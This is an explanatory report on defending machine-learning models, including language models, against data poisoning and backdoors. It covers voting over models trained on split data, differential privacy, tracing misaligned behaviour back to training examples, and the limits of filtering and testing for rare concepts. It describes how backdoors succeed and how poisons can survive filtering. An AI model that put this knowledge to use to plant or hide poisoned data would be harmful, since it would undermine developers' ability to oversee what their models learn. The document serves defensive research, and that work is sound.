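| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 60,000 | 1,200 | 95.9% | 448 |
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 60,000 | 3,000 | 93.4% | 509 |
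| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 50,000 | 50 | 70.2% | 9 |
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 50,000 | 250 | 55.7% | 5 |
| German traffic signs (GTSRB) | 39,209 | 50 | 89.2% | 20 |
| German traffic signs (GTSRB) | 39,209 | 100 | 55.9% | 4 |

Splitting the training data into more parts raises the maximum possible guarantee, but gives each model less data to learn from. Digits are easy enough to learn from 20 images per part, so the extra parts strengthened the guarantee. On the harder datasets, the models became so inaccurate that the guarantee shrank.

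A learner that needs less data eases this trade-off, as the Lethal Dose Conjecture predicts. Wang and colleagues, who proposed the conjecture, tested this with better data augmentation, which alters training images so that a model learns more from each one. Their models matched the earlier accuracy with half the data on CIFAR-10 and a quarter to a third of it on GTSRB, so the researchers could divide the data into more parts. This doubled certified robustness on CIFAR-10 and tripled it on GTSRB without loss of accuracy. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) strengthens the guarantee in another way, by reusing each example in several models.

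Dividing the training data reduces accuracy much more on a task with many classes. In *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks*, Wang and Feizi (2023) divided a reduced-resolution version of ImageNet, with 1.28 million images in 1,000 classes. Accuracy fell from 52.5% for a single model to 35.9% when the data was split into three parts and 18.3% when it was split into 16. Training 16 smaller models took less time than training one large one, but classifying the test images took about six to eight times as long.

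Voting protected against more poisons than the formula guarantees. A vote among 16 models can guarantee safety against at most eight poisons, but it cut the success rate of a 32-poison backdoor from 70.3% to 22.5%. Dividing the data leaves the share of poisons in each part about the same but reduces their number, here to about two per part. Wang and Feizi attribute the protection to this lower number, which agrees with Souly and colleagues' finding that a backdoor's success depends on the number of poisons. With 384 poisons, or 24 per part, the vote made almost no difference.

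### When no part has enough examples

Dividing the data also divides the clean examples of a rare concept, so there may be too few in each part for any model to learn it. Uniyal, Naidu and colleagues (2021), in *DP-SGD vs PATE*, showed this with PATE, a privacy method that also trains "teacher" models on separate parts of the data and combines their votes, with some random noise. They used 500 training images of the digit 8 and 5,000 of every other digit. The method worked best with ten teachers, each with about 50 images of an 8. With 250 teachers, each had about two, and accuracy on that digit fell to nearly zero. A guarantee that poisons cannot change the answer is of little use in that case, because the answer is likely to be wrong anyway.

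Suppose a model needs 50 clean examples to learn a concept. A developer with 2,000 examples can divide them among at most 40 models, which can guarantee safety against at most 20 poisons. With 20,000 examples, the limits are 400 models and 200 poisons, and with 100 examples, they are two models and one poison. The best possible guarantee is therefore proportional to the number of clean examples, so rare concepts get the least protection.

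Trusted data on related subjects can reduce the number of examples each model needs. Levine and Feizi also considered an attacker who can change labels but not images, in which case all the models can safely share features learned from the whole set of unlabelled images. With shared features, 1,000 models reached 89.0% accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 44.5% without them. The models with shared features also withstood 392 changed labels for at least half of the test images. This approach should help with a category that has a recognizable look, but much less with an isolated fact such as a company's founding date.

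Extending the method to a chatbot would be expensive, because a developer would have to train dozens of language models, each on a small fraction of the corpus. The developer would also have to find a way to combine the models' votes when they produce free text instead of choosing from a fixed list of labels.

### Limiting each example's influence

Differential privacy limits how much any one example can affect a trained model. Its purpose is to stop outsiders from working out whose data a developer used, but the same limit applies to a poison. Formally, if two datasets D and D′ differ in one example, a training method A must satisfy

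P[A(D) = t] ≤ e^ε · P[A(D′) = t]

for every possible result t. A smaller ε means a stricter limit. The usual method for neural networks, DP-SGD, caps the adjustment that each example can cause and adds random noise to every update.

The limit weakens quickly as the number of examples grows, because the factor for m examples is e^(mε). If ε is 0.1 and a model would give a false answer 1% of the time without poison, ten poisons can raise that to at most 2.7%, but for 50 poisons the bound is above 100% and guarantees nothing. In practice, developers often use a larger ε. Uniyal and colleagues tested values of 0.5, 5 and 15 on handwritten digits, and at 5 a single poison could in principle make an outcome 148 times as likely.

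The formula applies equally to false and true examples. If a model would answer an obscure question correctly 1% of the time with no relevant documents, ten honest documents can raise that to at most 2.7%. With thousands of clean examples of a concept, the limit is too loose to matter.

Feldman's theory predicts this drawback, since any cap on memorization makes a learner lose some useful rare examples. Feldman illustrated this with two groups of inputs, each made up of 5,000 subpopulations. One group had 50,000 training examples and the other had 10,000. Capping every memorization score at 0.5 added about 1.5 percentage points of error in the larger group and 3.5 in the smaller.

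Experiments have mostly found that DP-SGD reduces accuracy more for groups with few examples. In *Differential Privacy Has Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy*, Bagdasaryan, Poursaeed and Shmatikov (2019) found larger reductions for darker-skinned faces than for lighter-skinned ones, and for species with few photographs. In one experiment in *Removing Disparate Impact of Differentially Private Stochastic Gradient Descent on Model Accuracy* (2020), accuracy fell by 7 percentage points on well-represented classes and 68 on the under-represented one. But in two of that paper's other datasets, the minority did not always lose more. *Differential Privacy in Two-Layer Networks* (2026) offers a theoretical reason for such exceptions, which is that the loss also depends on the strength of a group's distinguishing features and on how much the cap cuts its updates.

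Some private training methods reduce the loss of accuracy on rare groups. On the rare digit, PATE was at least about twice as accurate as DP-SGD at the same ε. *What You See is What You Get* (2022) reports that sampling rare groups more often during private training narrowed the gap in accuracy between groups, although overall accuracy on celebrity photographs fell by around 8 points. More frequent sampling could undo the protection against poisoning, because any poisons in the rare group would also appear more often.

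Differential privacy now works for language models of a useful size. *VaultGemma* (2025) introduced what was then the largest open model trained with it from the start. Tests detected no memorized training text, but the model was less capable than models trained without differential privacy. The method also limits how much a model can learn from a few examples, so developers who want a model to know obscure facts have a particular reason to avoid it.

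### Tracing behaviour back to training data

A developer can also look for the training examples that caused a particular problem, rather than limit every example. The standard tool is an influence function, which estimates how a model's answer would change if one training example counted slightly more. *Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026), by a team led by the research group FAR.AI, notes that influence functions often pick out examples that merely share words with the answer. The team's method instead measures an example's influence on a concept. It takes a direction inside the model that represents a trait, such as malice, and estimates how much training on each example would strengthen that trait.

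Researchers tested Concept Influence on emergent misalignment by fine-tuning Qwen2.5-7B on four datasets covering opinions, medical advice, code and arithmetic, each with half good and half bad examples. They then ranked the examples by influence, removed some and retrained the model. Concept Influence separated harmful examples from harmless ones better than ordinary influence functions did on all four datasets.

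Most of the harm came from a small part of the data. The model scored about 1 out of 100 for malice after training on the full set of code examples, but around 10 after training on only the most influential 10–20%.

Concept Influence is as slow as the older method, taking 1,170 seconds to score 1,000 examples. A simpler version, Vector Filter, took 57 seconds because it only measures how strongly each example activates the chosen direction in the original model. At those speeds, scoring the 2.15 million fine-tuning examples of Olmo 3 Instruct would take about 29 days with Concept Influence and 34 hours with Vector Filter. Scoring all 3.87 billion pretraining documents with Vector Filter would take about seven years, unless the developer spread the work over many machines.

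Vector Filter also did well on a real dataset of conversations written by volunteers. Training Qwen2-7B on the whole dataset raised its instruction-following score from 38 to 67, but raised its malice score from 0.5 to 2.3. Training on only the 5% that Vector Filter ranked safest gave the same instruction-following score and a malice score of 0.8. The filter was less reliable when the bad examples looked unlike the behaviour they caused. On the arithmetic mistakes, it sometimes failed to identify the harmful examples at all, while Concept Influence still worked.

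Half the examples in each misalignment dataset were bad, so these results do not show that attribution can find a few hundred poisoned examples among millions. The closest test involved a backdoor in a model with only 33 million parameters. Kowal and colleagues compared the model's internal features before and after fine-tuning and identified the examples responsible without knowing the trigger, scoring 0.946 on a measure where 1 is perfect. In most other uses of attribution, a developer has to know which behaviour to investigate, and a change in a concept that users rarely ask about may go unnoticed.

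### The limits of filtering

Filtering out unusual examples is risky for rare concepts because genuine examples of them are unusual too. Jagielski and colleagues tested one defence that removed a group's genuine examples after poisoned examples had outnumbered them.

Filtering a large corpus can also flag too many clean documents for people to check. Suppose a corpus of 1 billion documents contains 200 poisons, and a filter wrongly flags 1% of the clean documents, or about 10 million. If only 2,000 clean documents concern the targeted concept, people could instead read all of those and the 200 poisons in about 73 hours, at two minutes each. Rarity helps the defender here, provided that someone knows which concept to check and has a reliable source to compare the documents with.

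Some poisons take effect only when mixed with clean data, so a developer also cannot judge a batch by training a test model on that batch alone. An audit has to test the mixture the developer plans to use. *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) found that some poisons survive data filtering, and recommends also checking where data came from, auditing whole datasets and auditing models after training.

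### Counting examples and testing rare subjects

A developer who knew which concepts had few examples could focus all of these defences on them. For safety behaviour, this would require counting examples by subject and language, and the published tables for Tülu 3 and Olmo 3 do not include those counts. If the 110,295 safety examples used to fine-tune Olmo 3 Instruct were spread evenly across 100 subjects in ten languages, each combination would have about 110. The real spread is unlikely to be even, so some combinations may have almost none.

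A useful count would also separate refusals from answers that comply, and record the stage of training. People would need to check a sample by hand, because an automatic search also matches irrelevant documents, as Kandpal and colleagues found.

Counting a concept's training examples can help identify where a model may be exposed to poisoning, but only testing can show whether its behaviour has changed. Average scores can hide the change, as they did for the models that Alber and colleagues poisoned with medical misinformation. If one request in 100,000 concerns a certain subject, a random test of 1,000 requests will almost certainly miss it.

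Testing each subject separately is feasible but laborious. If a model misbehaves on 5% of requests about a subject, 59 test prompts give a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. Covering 100 subjects in ten languages would take 59,000 prompts, and detecting a failure rate of 1% would take about five times as many. The developer would also need results from before the latest training for comparison, because some models already refuse less reliably in languages with little training data. Even thorough testing would miss a backdoor unless the prompts happened to contain its trigger.

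Outsiders cannot make these counts for most commercial models because the training data is private. Some developers have described what they remove, such as hazardous text at Anthropic and the Pravda network's sites for TildeOpen, but that does not show how many clean examples remain on a thinly covered subject. NIST's 2025 guidance ties the number of poisoned examples needed to the size of the targeted group, so a developer can use it to estimate exposure only after counting the examples in each group.
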